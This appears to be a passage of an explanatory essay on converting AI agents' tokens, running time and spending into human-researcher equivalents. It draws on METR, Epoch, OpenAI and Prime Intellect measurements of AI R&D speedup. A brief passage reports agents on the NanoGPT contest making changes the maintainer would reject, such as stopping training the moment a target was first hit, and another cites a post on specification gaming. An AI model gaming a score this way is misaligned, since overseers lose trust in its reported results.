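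Cotra thinks doubling the pace of progress takes an uplift of far more than 3.5. A model's capabilities depend on both its algorithms and the computing power used to train it. If only the algorithms improve faster, they must improve more than twice as fast for capabilities to advance twice as fast. Cotra estimates a factor of 2.5 to 3 and widens it to 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about how much of the speedup comes from AI. She then assumes that labor and computing power for experiments matter equally, so the pace of algorithmic improvement grows with the square root of labor. The required uplift is therefore between 2² and 3², or 4 to 9.

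Cotra raises this to about 10 because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. A laboratory that has worked at double speed for months needs a growing uplift to maintain that pace. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 instead of a square root, her range of 4 to 9 would become 3.5 to 7.4, so the choice of exponent explains only a small part of her disagreement with Kwa. The rest comes from her treatment of training and of easy ideas running out. Cotra notes that a tenfold uplift is close to the roughly 12-fold gain Anthropic staff report informally, though such self-reports have tended to be too high.

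### Checks against measured progress

A large uplift should eventually make the models improve faster. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the most thorough check of this so far. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and conducted about fifteen interviews. They estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3.

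The public part of the evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

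METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. AI alone would then raise the pace to about 1.8 times the old rate, and Greenblatt's formula would imply a researcher uplift of 2.9, close to Kwa's 2.83. This agreement is weaker than it looks, because the same calculation gives uplifts of 1.5 and 5.7 for METR's lowest and highest figures of 1.3 and 3, and Cotra's reasoning, applied to the same report, gives about 10.

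Some of the acceleration may have causes other than agents. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd pointed out that Anthropic had been lagging on the index and may have just caught up. Todd also suggested that the company may have made an unusually large increase in training compute, since Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor. METR accepts that factors other than AI probably contributed to the speedup in late 2025. It attributes most of the current speedup to AI, but largely on the basis of evidence that Anthropic redacted, so readers cannot fully check that conclusion.

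Even so, Anthropic's April statement now looks out of date. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that the company's models had crossed its early warning threshold by mid-July. According to Cotra, Anthropic said in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration.

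Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant speedup in its own progress in October 2026, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt. The next month its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building new models a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International. An unchanged pace does not prove that agents saved no labor. An uplift of 1.44 would mean a 22% speedup, which could easily be too small to detect in a noisy capability index. As ideas get harder to find, laboratories also need more and more labor to keep the same pace, so agents might have supplied some of the growth that would otherwise have come from hiring.

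In a model by Cunningham and colleagues, AI progress starts to accelerate itself if each additional point on the Epoch index raises research productivity by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when there was no conclusive evidence that AI sped up engineers. If the fourfold gain in Anthropic's staff survey is taken at face value, productivity rose by about 9% per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09), which is below the 15% threshold.

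They consider even 9% too high, because the survey probably exaggerates the uplift and labor is only one input to research. With Greenblatt's exponent, a fourfold uplift would speed up R&D by a factor of 2.14, or about 5% per point. They also expect the gain per point to increase as models improve, so an average over 16 points may underestimate what the latest models add.

### From a speedup to a headcount

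In the invented team-week, the upper estimate of uplift was 1.44. If output is proportional to the number of people, 14.4 researchers without agents would match the ten who have them, so the agents are worth 4.4 extra researchers. This equals the net credit calculated earlier because both figures come from the same 176 hours saved.

But output probably grows more slowly than headcount. If it grows with headcount raised to a power λ, matching an uplift of U takes U^(1/λ) times as many people. With λ = 0.5, the 10-person team would need 10 × 1.44² = 20.7 people to match its uplift of 1.44 without agents, so the agents are worth 10.7 extra researchers.

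| Output grows with headcount to the power | Extra researchers at an uplift of 1.44 | Extra researchers at an uplift of 1.08 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (in proportion) | 4.4 | 0.8 |
| 0.75 | 6.3 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 (square root) | 10.7 | 1.7 |
| 0.3 | 23.7 | 2.9 |

The last column uses the lower estimate of the team's uplift, which assumed that the team kept its old mix of tasks. The less useful additional people are, the more researchers the agents appear to be worth. A company can therefore report a larger number of "digital researchers" by assuming that human researchers work badly in large groups.

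Kwa calls the two ways of expressing the gain *serial* and *parallel* uplift. A serial uplift of 2 is as useful as having every researcher do everything twice as fast, and a parallel uplift of 2 is as useful as having twice as many researchers. Serial uplift is more useful than parallel uplift of the same size because much of research happens in sequence. Suppose an investigation takes five experiments, and each result determines what to try next. A researcher who thinks twice as fast halves the thinking time at all five steps. An additional researcher can't plan the third experiment until the second experiment has finished, so she works on something else, perhaps a less promising idea or one a colleague is already trying. People in larger teams also spend more time telling each other what they have found.

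Nobody seems to have measured the size of this penalty for AI research. Tadepalli's model includes it as a "stepping-on-toes" parameter, which can take any value above 0 and up to 1, but the historical data can't be used to estimate it separately from how fast ideas get harder to find. The square root is therefore an assumption, and the range of possible headcounts has no firm upper limit.

Cotra's square root describes a different penalty, which comes from the shortage of computing power and applies to faster researchers too. A company that hired people without buying chips would face both penalties. Under Greenblatt's formula, it could double its R&D pace by making its researchers 3.5 times as fast. If labor also grew only with the square root of headcount, doubling the pace by hiring would take about 12 times as many people.

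All these calculations assume that the additional workers can do the whole job. Tadepalli objects to the standard formula because it implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. In Tadepalli's alternative, AI can do only a share of research tasks, and people must do the rest.

Suppose the team of ten gets AI labor equivalent to 90 more researchers, but the AI can do only half of the tasks, so the people move to the other half. With Tadepalli's elasticity of 0.61, and ignoring the penalty for parallel work, the team produces as much as 42 researchers who can do all the tasks, rather than 100. The AI labor therefore adds the equivalent of 32 researchers. Even unlimited AI labor would raise the team's output only to that of 59 researchers.

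## Converting tokens and running time into workdays

The 90 researchers' worth of AI labor in that example is an assumption. Forecasters who need an estimate often start with how long the agents ran or how much text they produced, because software logs both automatically and nobody has to judge whether a task is finished. They then divide that by how much one person does in a day. The choice of divisor can change the answer more than a thousandfold.

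### Which tokens to count

A *token* is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes, usually a short word or part of a longer one. Three English words make about four tokens. *Generated tokens*, also called output tokens, are the ones the model writes, including any written reasoning. *Input tokens* are the ones it reads, such as instructions, files and the results of commands.

Agents read far more than they write, because at every step the model receives the whole record of the task so far. Most of this is *cached input*, meaning text that the model processed at an earlier step. The company running the model keeps the intermediate results, so rereading takes much less computation, and usually charges less for it.

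Suppose an agent starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and files. At each step it writes 500 tokens and gets back 1,500 tokens of results. After 100 steps it has generated 50,000 tokens, but its input adds up to 10.9 million, more than 98% of which the model had read or written before. A company could truthfully report either number for this task, though the second is 218 times the first. If the task took 200 steps, the agent would generate twice as many tokens but read almost four times as many, because it rereads a longer record at each later step.

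*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), a study of coding agents, found that input accounts for most of their cost, even with caching. Smith (2026), in *How are AI agents spending your tokens?*, reports that the study also found that agents' coding tasks use about 1,000 times as many tokens as chatting about code. A rule of thumb from the chatbot era could therefore be off by a factor of about 1,000 if applied to an agent's total token count.

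### Seven million digital workers

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated how many human-equivalent "digital workers" OpenAI had the hardware to deploy on tasks its models could already do. Epoch calls the calculation speculative but shows every step, so it is a good example of the method.

Epoch first estimated how many tokens OpenAI's models generated each day. It did this in two ways:

- **From hardware.** OpenAI was running its models on the equivalent of about 480,000 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip. If the chips work at 5% to 30% of their theoretical speed, they can do roughly 10²⁵ calculations a day. GPT-5 probably needs 100 to 600 billion calculations per token, which gives somewhere between 10 trillion and 100 trillion tokens.
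- **From usage.** ChatGPT was sending around 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens each, that makes 16 trillion tokens. Other companies' software, which uses the models directly, might add a quarter, for a total of 20 trillion.

Epoch combined these into a median of 19 trillion tokens a day, which it found reassuringly close to a figure of 35 trillion for Google's models. But the Google figure comes from a report of tokens "processed", which may include input tokens, so the two figures may not be comparable.

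People think at about 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour workday. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by 240,000 gives about 80 million workers. This treats one token from GPT-5 as worth one token of human thought, which Epoch doubts. For example, GPT-5 can translate a text using far fewer tokens than a person's thinking would take.

Epoch's other divisor comes from METR's software tasks. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, so matching an eight-hour day takes 0.8 million to 8 million tokens. That gives between 2.4 million and 24 million workers. This conversion is better grounded because it uses tasks that both people and the model have done. But it covers only software tasks, and even for those the high estimate is ten times the low one.

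Epoch combined the two methods and estimated a median of 7 million digital workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million, a roughly 750-fold range. The median depends heavily on how much weight each method gets, because their estimates differ by a factor of 3 to 33.

Earlier forecasts often compared computing power directly with the human brain instead of counting tokens. If a brain does 10¹⁵ calculations a second, 10²⁵ calculations a day are enough for about 100,000 brains. Epoch describes this as around 500 times smaller than its own estimate, though its estimate of 7 million is only 70 times larger. The brain method assumes work around the clock, and counting only eight hours a day would raise the result to about 350,000. A larger problem is that nobody knows how many calculations a brain does. Even if we knew, a model might need far more or far fewer than a person to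 do the same job.

Epoch warns that 7 million digital workers could not do the jobs of 7 million employees, because the models could not do many tasks with any amount of computing. In research, labor that can do only some of the tasks soon stops adding much, as in Tadepalli's model. This would limit what the digital workers could contribute, even though 1% of them would outnumber the combined staff of the leading AI laboratories, which Epoch puts at around 10,000, by seven to one.

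### Inputs that have aged

Most of the inputs to Epoch's estimate were out of date within a year. The number of calculations per token depends on the number of active parameters, which Epoch guessed was 50 to 300 billion for GPT-5. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5, so that guess no longer describes its leading models. Epoch reached 4 billion daily messages by extrapolating from June 2025 at 5.8-fold growth a year. Another year at that rate would have brought the number to 23 billion.

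The figure of 4,000 tokens per message is probably the most outdated, since people have moved from chatting to delegating. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues report in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025. Agents also make the hardware estimate less reliable. Epoch notes that when a model generates text with a long context, memory speed usually limits the chips, so they do fewer useful calculations.

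The same growth shows why more tokens need not mean more workers. The median person in a legal role at OpenAI generated 13 times as many tokens in June as in November, according to Johnston and colleagues, and OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* gives a 32-fold rise for customer support. It is hard to believe that the lawyers did 13 times as much legal work. They had mostly switched from a chatbot to agents, which use more tokens for almost any task.

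The human thinking speed of 380 words a minute is as reliable as it was in 2025, but it was always the least reliable part of the conversion. The number of tokens per finished task would be a better basis, but the 2026 evidence suggests that it varies too much to be used as a fixed rate. Smith reports that cost varied by up to a factor of 30 when the same agent repeated the same task. If a task takes a person three hours, a fixed rate that correctly credits the cheapest run with three hours could credit the most expensive one with 90.

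It is also hard to correct for this in advance. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* asked agents to predict their own token use before starting. Their predictions were consistently too low and correlated only weakly to moderately with actual use. How hard a task is for people was not a dependable guide either, because some tasks that are simple for a person are very hard for an agent. This is a direct problem for Epoch's METR-based divisor, which assumes that each hour of human work corresponds to a certain number of tokens.

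Token use also depends on how well people write instructions. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) compared ways of specifying the same coding tasks and found that careful specification substantially reduced token use on some of them. A team that learned to write better instructions would therefore appear to employ fewer digital workers, even if it finished more work.

### OpenAI's agent-workdays

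OpenAI's agent-workday counts running time, which avoids having to decide what a token is worth. Before June 2026, agents ran for fewer hours in total than the research organization's people worked. By mid-August, there were 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this means 24.8 hours of running time for each eight-hour human day, spread over agents working in parallel. The total includes agents that other agents started.

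By October the average had reached 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day, or about 46 hours of running time, according to The Rundown AI. It calls this an elevenfold increase, so the starting level must have been about half an agent-workday. More than two thirds of researchers had at least four agents running at the busiest moment of an average day.

The August figure, which OpenAI describes as "agent-workdays of effort", measures how much agents were used, though readers may picture three extra colleagues for every researcher. Suppose one agent finishes a three-hour task in 20 minutes, while another works on a similar task for eight hours and fails. The first adds 0.04 agent-workdays to the total and the second adds a full agent-workday. Since agents are often several times faster than people on tasks they complete, running time understates their successful work, and it also includes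 failures that should count for nothing.

Some running time involves hardly any work. An agent that monitors a training run may spend most of the night waiting for the next reading, and whether those hours count depends on how the company defines running time. Splitting a job among four agents can also raise the total running time, because each has to read the same files before it can start.

OpenAI's survey about giving up colleagues allows a rough check. It implied an uplift of 1.67, which would make the agents worth about 0.67 of a colleague to each researcher. Each researcher was using about 5.7 agent-workdays per day at the time, so about 8.5 agent-workdays would match one human workday. The question was hypothetical and people may have answered it carelessly, but they would have to have understated the agents' value by a factor of about 8.5 for an agent-workday to be worth a researcher's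 workday.

OpenAI's activity data also suggest that AI use has grown much faster than output. In *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026), LessWrong user Grendel1209 read the company's November charts as showing that researchers' token use had risen by about 900% since July, while experiments per researcher had nearly leveled out. Grendel1209 argues that this is a reason to doubt METR's finding that AI had nearly doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, since OpenAI's models are not far behind Anthropic's.

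That inference seems too strong. A chip shortage can limit the number of experiments no matter how much labor is available, and agents could be improving the design or analysis of each experiment without increasing the number run. Still, a forecaster who assumed in July that the number of tokens per experiment would stay fixed would have been badly wrong by November.

### What OpenAI's researchers spend

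OpenAI also reports how much its researchers' use of agents would cost at the prices it charges outside customers. The figures up to August in this table come from OpenAI's September report, and software developer Simon Willison read some of them off its chart. The October figure is from The Rundown AI.

| Month in 2026 | Median agent use per researcher per day |
|---|---|
| February | Near zero |
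| April | About $50 |
| June | About $150 |
| August | Over $600 |
| October | $2,400 |

The median doubled four times from June to October. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, found the same pace by fitting curves to the company's data. The heaviest users are far above the median. In August, a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 a day, and Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, puts the top of the range at $23,000.

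AI labor appears to be growing faster when measured by spending than by running time. Between August and October, agent-workdays per human workday rose by about 84%, while median spending rose by about 300%. Part of the difference may come from comparing average running time with median spending. If heavy use spread from a few enthusiasts to typical researchers, the median would rise faster than the average. Researchers may also have switched to more expensive models, or to models that produce more tokens per hour.

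The dollar amounts are based on list prices, not OpenAI's actual costs. Mink notes in *OpenAI’s research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage* that list prices do not reveal what the company pays internally. The difference matters when inferring the value of the work from the spending. If researchers had to pay for agents out of a budget that could otherwise hire people, spending $2,400 a day would be good evidence that they got at least that much value. But if agents are effectively free to them, they have reason to use one for even the slightest benefit.

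### Comparing the cost with wages

Agent use can also be converted to human labor by comparing costs, provided that the agent and the human complete the same task. In Epoch AI's example, a software engineer might earn $50 to $100 for an hour of debugging. GPT-5 would use 100,000 to a million tokens for the same work, which costs $1 to $10 at $10 per million generated tokens. The agent is therefore between 5 and 100 times cheaper.

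This leaves out most of what a team would pay for, starting with input tokens. If new input costs $1.25 per million tokens and cached input costs 12.5 cents, the 100-step task described earlier would cost $0.50 for the agent's 50,000 generated tokens, $0.20 for new input and $1.34 for cached input. The total is $2.04, about four times the cost of the generated tokens alone. Without caching, it would be about $14.

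The comparison also has to include supervision and failures. If an agent succeeds at a share p of tasks that take a person H hours, and each attempt takes s hours of supervision, delegating saves an average of pH − s hours per task. With human time worth w dollars an hour, delegating saves money only if the agent's bill per attempt is below

(pH − s) × w

For the invented team, pH − s is the 0.88 hours per task calculated earlier. At $75 an hour, the middle of Epoch's wage range, using agents is worthwhile if an attempt costs less than $66. The team's agents generate 120 million tokens in the week. Assuming the same prices and proportions of input as in the 100-step task, the bill is about $4,900, or $24 per attempt, so using agents is worthwhile. Including supervision, each credited hour of work costs the team about $45, compared with $75 for an hour of a person's time. That makes agents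 cheaper than people, but by far less than 5 to 100 times.

At OpenAI's rate of spending, delegating could instead lose money. If each of the ten researchers used $600 worth of agents a day, as the median OpenAI researcher did in August, the weekly bill would be $30,000, or $150 per attempt. Delegating would then save money only if an hour of a researcher's time was worth more than $170, or about $340,000 for a 2,000-hour year. A leading laboratory may well pay its researchers more than that, and it can run its own models for less than the list price. The same agents could therefore save money for OpenAI but not for a university group.

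METR's "expenditure horizon" compares people and agents at equal cost. It makes the requirement of equal results precise for optimization problems, where both work to improve the same score. METR illustrates it with NanoGPT, a small language-model training program that people compete to speed up. With this method, no one has to decide how many tokens equal an hour of thought. But without a score that both the person and the agent can improve, there is no way to tell when their results are equal.

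### The team-week in tokens, hours and dollars

Each method gives a different number of researchers for the invented week. A person's week is 40 hours, or five of Epoch's eight-hour days.

| Method | Calculation | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking speed | 120 million tokens / (5 × 240,000) | 100 |
| Running time | 1,240 hours / 40 | 31 |
| Tokens used on METR tasks | 120 million tokens / (5 × 0.8 to 8 million) | 3 to 30 |
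| Wages that the agents' bill would pay | $4,900 to $30,000 / (40 × $75) | 1.6 to 10 |
| Brain computation | 120 million × 100 to 600 billion calculations / (40 hours at 10¹⁵ a second) | 0.08 to 0.5 |

The last row uses Epoch's guess for GPT-5 and ignores the computation needed for reading input. Including all input would change the first row even more. If the agents' ratio of input to output matched that of the 100-step task, their total would be about 26 billion tokens, and the thinking-speed method would convert the same week into 22,000 researchers.

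The thinking-speed figure of 100 is about 3.2 times the running-time figure of 31 because the agents generate about 97,000 tokens per hour of running time, 3.2 times the 30,000 that Epoch attributes to an hour of human thought. Improvements that help the team can make the agents count as fewer researchers. If the team moved the same model to chips that ran it twice as fast, the agents would finish the same 92 tasks in 620 hours and count as 15.5 researchers instead of 31. A model that solved the tasks with half as many tokens would halve the thinking-speed figure.

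The team could replace Epoch's divisors with its own. Its agents' gross credit was 276 hours, so they generated about 435,000 tokens per credited hour, or 3.5 million per eight-hour day. This is well inside Epoch's range for METR tasks. Dividing the week's tokens by this rate gives 6.9 researchers, but that only restates the gross credit, before subtracting supervision. To calculate the rate, the team first had to estimate how long its completed tasks would have taken by hand, and that estimate already gives the gross credit without using tokens.

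A rate like this is more useful for estimating a week that nobody has examined task by task. If the team generated 180 million tokens the following week on similar tasks with the same model, it could guess that its gross credit was about 10 researchers, or somewhat fewer if the extra tokens achieved less. The rate would not apply to different work. OpenAI's agents succeeded about three times as often at monitoring training runs as at writing serving code. Even if every attempt used the same number of tokens and every task took a person equally long, a credited hour of serving code would therefore take about three times as many tokens as a credited hour of monitoring.

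## Why agent-hours do not add up like human hours

Any fixed exchange rate between agents and people, such as 435,000 tokens per credited hour, implies that doubling spending on agents doubles the human-equivalent work. This is reasonable if the extra money pays for more tasks of the same kind, but it usually fails if the money goes into the same task, because agents tend to make most of their progress early and then slow down more than people do.

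### Two curves for one task

METR's review of capability measures typically draws graphs of score against spending on a single task so that the agent's curve rises steeply and then flattens, while the human curve climbs more slowly but keeps rising until it crosses the agent's. The agent gets a better result on budgets below the crossing, and people do better on budgets above it.

In the earlier example, people made a training program 1.5 times as fast after 8 hours of work and 1.8 times as fast after 20. Suppose an agent makes it 1.5 times as fast for the price of one human hour, 1.55 times for the price of 8, and 1.6 times for the price of 20. The table shows how long people would need to match each result, assuming they progress steadily between hours 8 and 20.

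| Agent's budget, in human hours of equal cost | Speed reached | Human hours to match it | Researchers the agent is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5× | 8 | 8 |
| 8 | 1.55× | 10 | 1.25 |
| 20 | 1.6× | 12 | 0.6 |

The same agent on the same task is equivalent to eight researchers or to 0.6 of one, depending on the time budget. Raising the budget from 8 hours to 20 adds only two hours of equivalent human work.

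The curves cross at a little over 10 hours, but the team should stop the agent well before then. The smallest of the three budgets saves the most time, because the team gets 8 hours of work for one hour spent. A person can then take over, if she can improve the agent's version as easily as her own.

Even if an agent beats a person on a budget of $1,000, running it twice may not double the gain. METR's *Expenditure Horizon* (2026) explains this with an "apple-picking" model, in which agents can find only some kinds of improvement. An agent quickly picks the apples it can reach, leaving few for a second run. A person picks more slowly but can reach higher. In this model, past work by agents lowers their performance relative to people, while past work by people leaves it unchanged. An exchange rate that a laboratory measured soon after adopting agents could therefore overstate the value of their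 work a few months later.

### What $10,000 of agent work bought

Agents from 2024 already showed this pattern. In November 2024, METR released RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research-engineering tasks, with data from 71 attempts by human experts and results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-preview. The agents did better than the experts on small time budgets and worse on large ones. The human and agent performance curves crossed in a similar way on PaperBench, a 2025 benchmark in which agents try to reproduce published AI research. Those models are long out of date, so the results are better evidence that the curves can cross than of where they cross now.

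In July 2026, METR used the crossing to define the expenditure horizon, the largest budget at which an agent still matches or beats people who spend the same. METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT contest, in which contributors train a model to reach a fixed level of accuracy as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, they cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 successive records.

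To estimate the cost of human progress, METR interviewed two of the most active contributors. They recalled spending 142 hours, mostly on ideas that failed, to set six records with a combined improvement of 9.8%. METR also had a language model estimate the hours behind the other records, and scaled its estimates up because it had underestimated the interviewees' hours. This gave roughly 16 hours per 1% improvement, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour. That cost stayed about the same as the training time fell from three minutes to one and a half, so human hours did roughly add up on this problem. Earlier records had cost only about $200 per 1%, largely because contributors borrowed ideas other researchers had already worked out.

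Six models then worked alone, starting from record 78. Each could spend up to $10,000 over five days, including the cost of chips for experiments. METR retested their solutions and found that the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were noise, so their horizons were zero. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a final improvement of about 1.5%.

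METR also recalculated the horizons on the assumption that a 1% improvement costs people $1,000 or $10,000. Since the agent and human results are equal wherever the curves cross, the three horizons give three points on the agent's own curve. For Opus 4.8, they are:

| Spent on the agent | Improvement | Cost of the same improvement by people, at $2,500 per 1% | Human work per agent dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
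| $120 | 0.12% | $300 | $2.50 |
| $3,300 | 1.32% | $3,300 | $1.00 |
| $14,400 | 1.44% | $3,600 | $0.25 |

The last row is above METR's spending limit, so its figure is presumably based on the assumption that the agent would have found nothing more. GPT-5.5's improvement levelled off within the limit, rising only from 0.92% to 0.94% when its spending increased from $2,300 to $9,400.

The horizon is uncertain, ranging from $120 to $14,400 for the same agent depending on what METR assumes people cost. The flattening doesn't depend on that assumption, but the comparison with people may still be unfair. The human line combines the work of 38 contributors with different ideas, while each agent curve comes from one model working alone. A single person with $10,000, or 67 hours, might have run out of ideas too. Record 78 also already included some improvements made by AI, which would leave fewer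 for the next agent to find under the apple-picking model.

Other choices favored the agents. The table counts all their improvements, but the contest's maintainer would have accepted only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's. One rejected change stopped training as soon as the model first reached the target.

### Longer runs by newer models

The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that METR did not test Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Prime Intellect, an AI computing company, ran all three on another track of the same contest, where contributors may change only the optimizer (the method for adjusting the model during training) and some related settings. The score is the number of training steps. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* compares 153 runs by 18 models without internet access. The runs started at 3,290 steps, and the human record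 was 2,600.

| Model | Steps cut in the first 24 hours | Steps cut by the end | Length of run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 280 | 564 | 8.7 days |
| Claude Opus 5 | 245 | 370 | 2.9 days |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 110 | 272 | 3.0 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 130 | 248 | 6.1 days |

Fable 5 took almost nine days to double its first-day gain. Opus 4.8, which had leveled off in METR's test, gained about 2.5 times as much in three days as in one in Prime Intellect's test. This is probably because Prime Intellect's agents started far behind the record, with plenty of known kinds of improvement left to find, while METR's started close to it. The results are also noisy, and Prime Intellect mostly extended the runs that looked promising after a day.

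Converting these steps into researcher-hours requires knowing how much work it takes people to cut them. If later steps are harder for people too, the 284 steps that Fable 5 cut after the first day may represent more human work than the first 280. Counting tokens wouldn't help, because GPT-5.6 Sol used 2.9 billion, 3.6 times as many as Fable 5, and cut fewer than half as many steps.

Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* found that most models came up with similar ideas and none invented a fundamentally new method. They differed more in how they ran experiments. Weaker models dropped an idea after one bad run or because of a bug in their own code. Stronger models repeated experiments with borderline results and returned to old failures after other parts of the program had changed. An agent that works this way gains more from an extra day, so the number of human hours equivalent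 to an agent-hour can change with every new model.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has found a similar change in cybersecurity. Until late 2025, many models soon stopped making progress, however large their token budget. AISI reports that newer models can make good use of 10 to 50 times as many tokens as evaluators typically allow. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task lengthens the best models' 80% time horizon on cybersecurity tasks from about 2 hours to 14. A limit 20 times as high therefore makes the horizon only about seven times as long.

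### Repeated attempts

Instead of letting one agent work longer, a team can start it several times on the same task. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Attempts by the same model are rarely independent, as GPT-5's results near its horizon showed. If they were, ten attempts with a 50% chance of success each would almost guarantee a success. But if a model always succeeds on a third of tasks, always fails on another third and succeeds half the time on the rest, its average success rate is 50% with one attempt, 58% with two, and at most 67% with any number.

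Separate runs repeat good ideas too. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports that Fable found a method absent from the public history of a contest to train an image classifier quickly, and that four of its five runs used some form of it. The discovery suggests that newer models can find less obvious ideas, but the five runs did not produce five separate discoveries.

Extra attempts also help only if something can pick out the successful one. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from May 2025 to March 2026 on several benchmarks. It compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones that had the same total token budget, and counted the ten as a success if any of them was right. Using ten attempts raised the success rate from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions,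 but only from 67% to 70% on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of real software problems. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, three of the newest models did worse with ten attempts because they made better use of one long attempt.

Achieving the 61% requires someone who already knows the answers. A user who has ten different answers to an exam question and no way to check them can't get that gain. McFadyen and colleagues also let models submit repeatedly within one attempt. On the exam, this added 25 percentage points when the software showed the model whether each answer was right, and 9 when it didn't. Even the 9 points overstate the benefit, because a correct answer counted no matter what the model submitted afterwards. On a medical benchmark, models often gave a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. In a small pilot, using a language model to choose among the answers recovered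 much of the loss on some benchmarks.

A 2024 study by Brown and colleagues, which METR quotes in its review, found that the share of problems solved at least once kept rising as the number of attempts grew 10,000-fold. But without an automatic checker, common ways of choosing an answer, such as majority vote, stopped improving after several hundred attempts.

A person can check the results, but checking soon takes up the time the agent saved. Suppose the invented team spends 30 minutes supervising each task, 20 of them checking the result. Rejecting nine failed attempts would then take three hours, as long as doing the task by hand.

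### Many short tasks and one long one

A fixed exchange rate works better across different tasks than within a single task. Among the software and cybersecurity tasks that agents solved, AISI found that the fewest tokens any agent needed rose roughly in proportion to the time a human would need, though with a lot of variation. The exact relationship is unclear. AISI's fitted curve implies that a task 60 times as long takes about 18 to 60 times as many tokens, but AISI also says that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens and an hour-long task takes millions, which suggests a steeper rise. The data leave out tasks that no agent solved, so they don't show how many tokens harder tasks would take.

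Even where the conversion rate from tokens to human hours holds, the tokens have to be used in a single attempt. AISI's simulated network attack "The Last Ones" would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. Thirty separate attempts with a million tokens each would use 30 million tokens in total, but probably none of them would complete the attack.

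A thousand one-hour tasks can start at once, and a failure in one doesn't affect the others. In a thousand-hour project, many steps have to wait for earlier ones, and one unnoticed mistake can spoil everything after it. An agent that gets 99% of one-hour tasks right will complete about 990 of a thousand separate tasks correctly. If a project needs a thousand such steps in a row and nobody corrects any errors, its chance of success is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000.

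Agents correct some of their own errors, especially when they can check their work as they go. In MirrorCode, a benchmark from Epoch AI and METR, agents rebuild existing programs from scratch. METR reported in April 2026 that agents could complete jobs that would take a person weeks, including a program of 16,000 lines. But they could check every part of the copy against the original program. A research project of the same length rarely has such a standard to check against, and someone must first decide which steps it needs.

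The invented team's agents ran for 1,240 hours, or 6.2 hours for each of 200 separate tasks, and earned a gross credit of 276 human hours. If the team had used the same running time for ten attempts at each of 20 tasks, the gross credit would have been at most 60 hours, even if the agents had completed every task.

Suppose that the 200 tasks are consecutive steps of one project, with one agent working on each step. Each step then takes the 8.32 hours calculated earlier for a researcher who waits for the agents. If the agents run only during working hours, the project takes 1,664 hours, or almost 42 weeks. One researcher could do it by hand in 15 weeks. The agents would still save her 176 hours of labor, but the project would finish about half a year later. Agents can run overnight, but they would have to complete about 2.7 steps per working day to keep up with her. The 31 researchers from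 the running-time conversion would be no faster than one, because the steps can't be done in parallel.

### When agents win at every budget

The curves cross only if agents' returns diminish faster than people's, and METR expects that this will eventually stop being true. If an agent beats people at every budget, its expenditure horizon has no finite value. METR notes that if agents did this throughout frontier AI research and development, the work would count as automated under many existing definitions.

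A ratio of costs would still be meaningful. For a chosen score, divide what people would have to spend to reach it by what the agent spends. If this ratio c is the same for every score, the two curves have the same shape and

s_A(x) = s_H(cx)

where s_A(x) and s_H(x) are the scores that the agent and people reach after spending x. The agent's spending of x is then worth cx of human spending, so doubling one doubles the other. This is the case in which a fixed exchange rate is correct. In the training-program example, by contrast, the ratio is 8 at a speed of 1.5 and only 0.6 at a speed of 1.6, so a single rate would be misleading.

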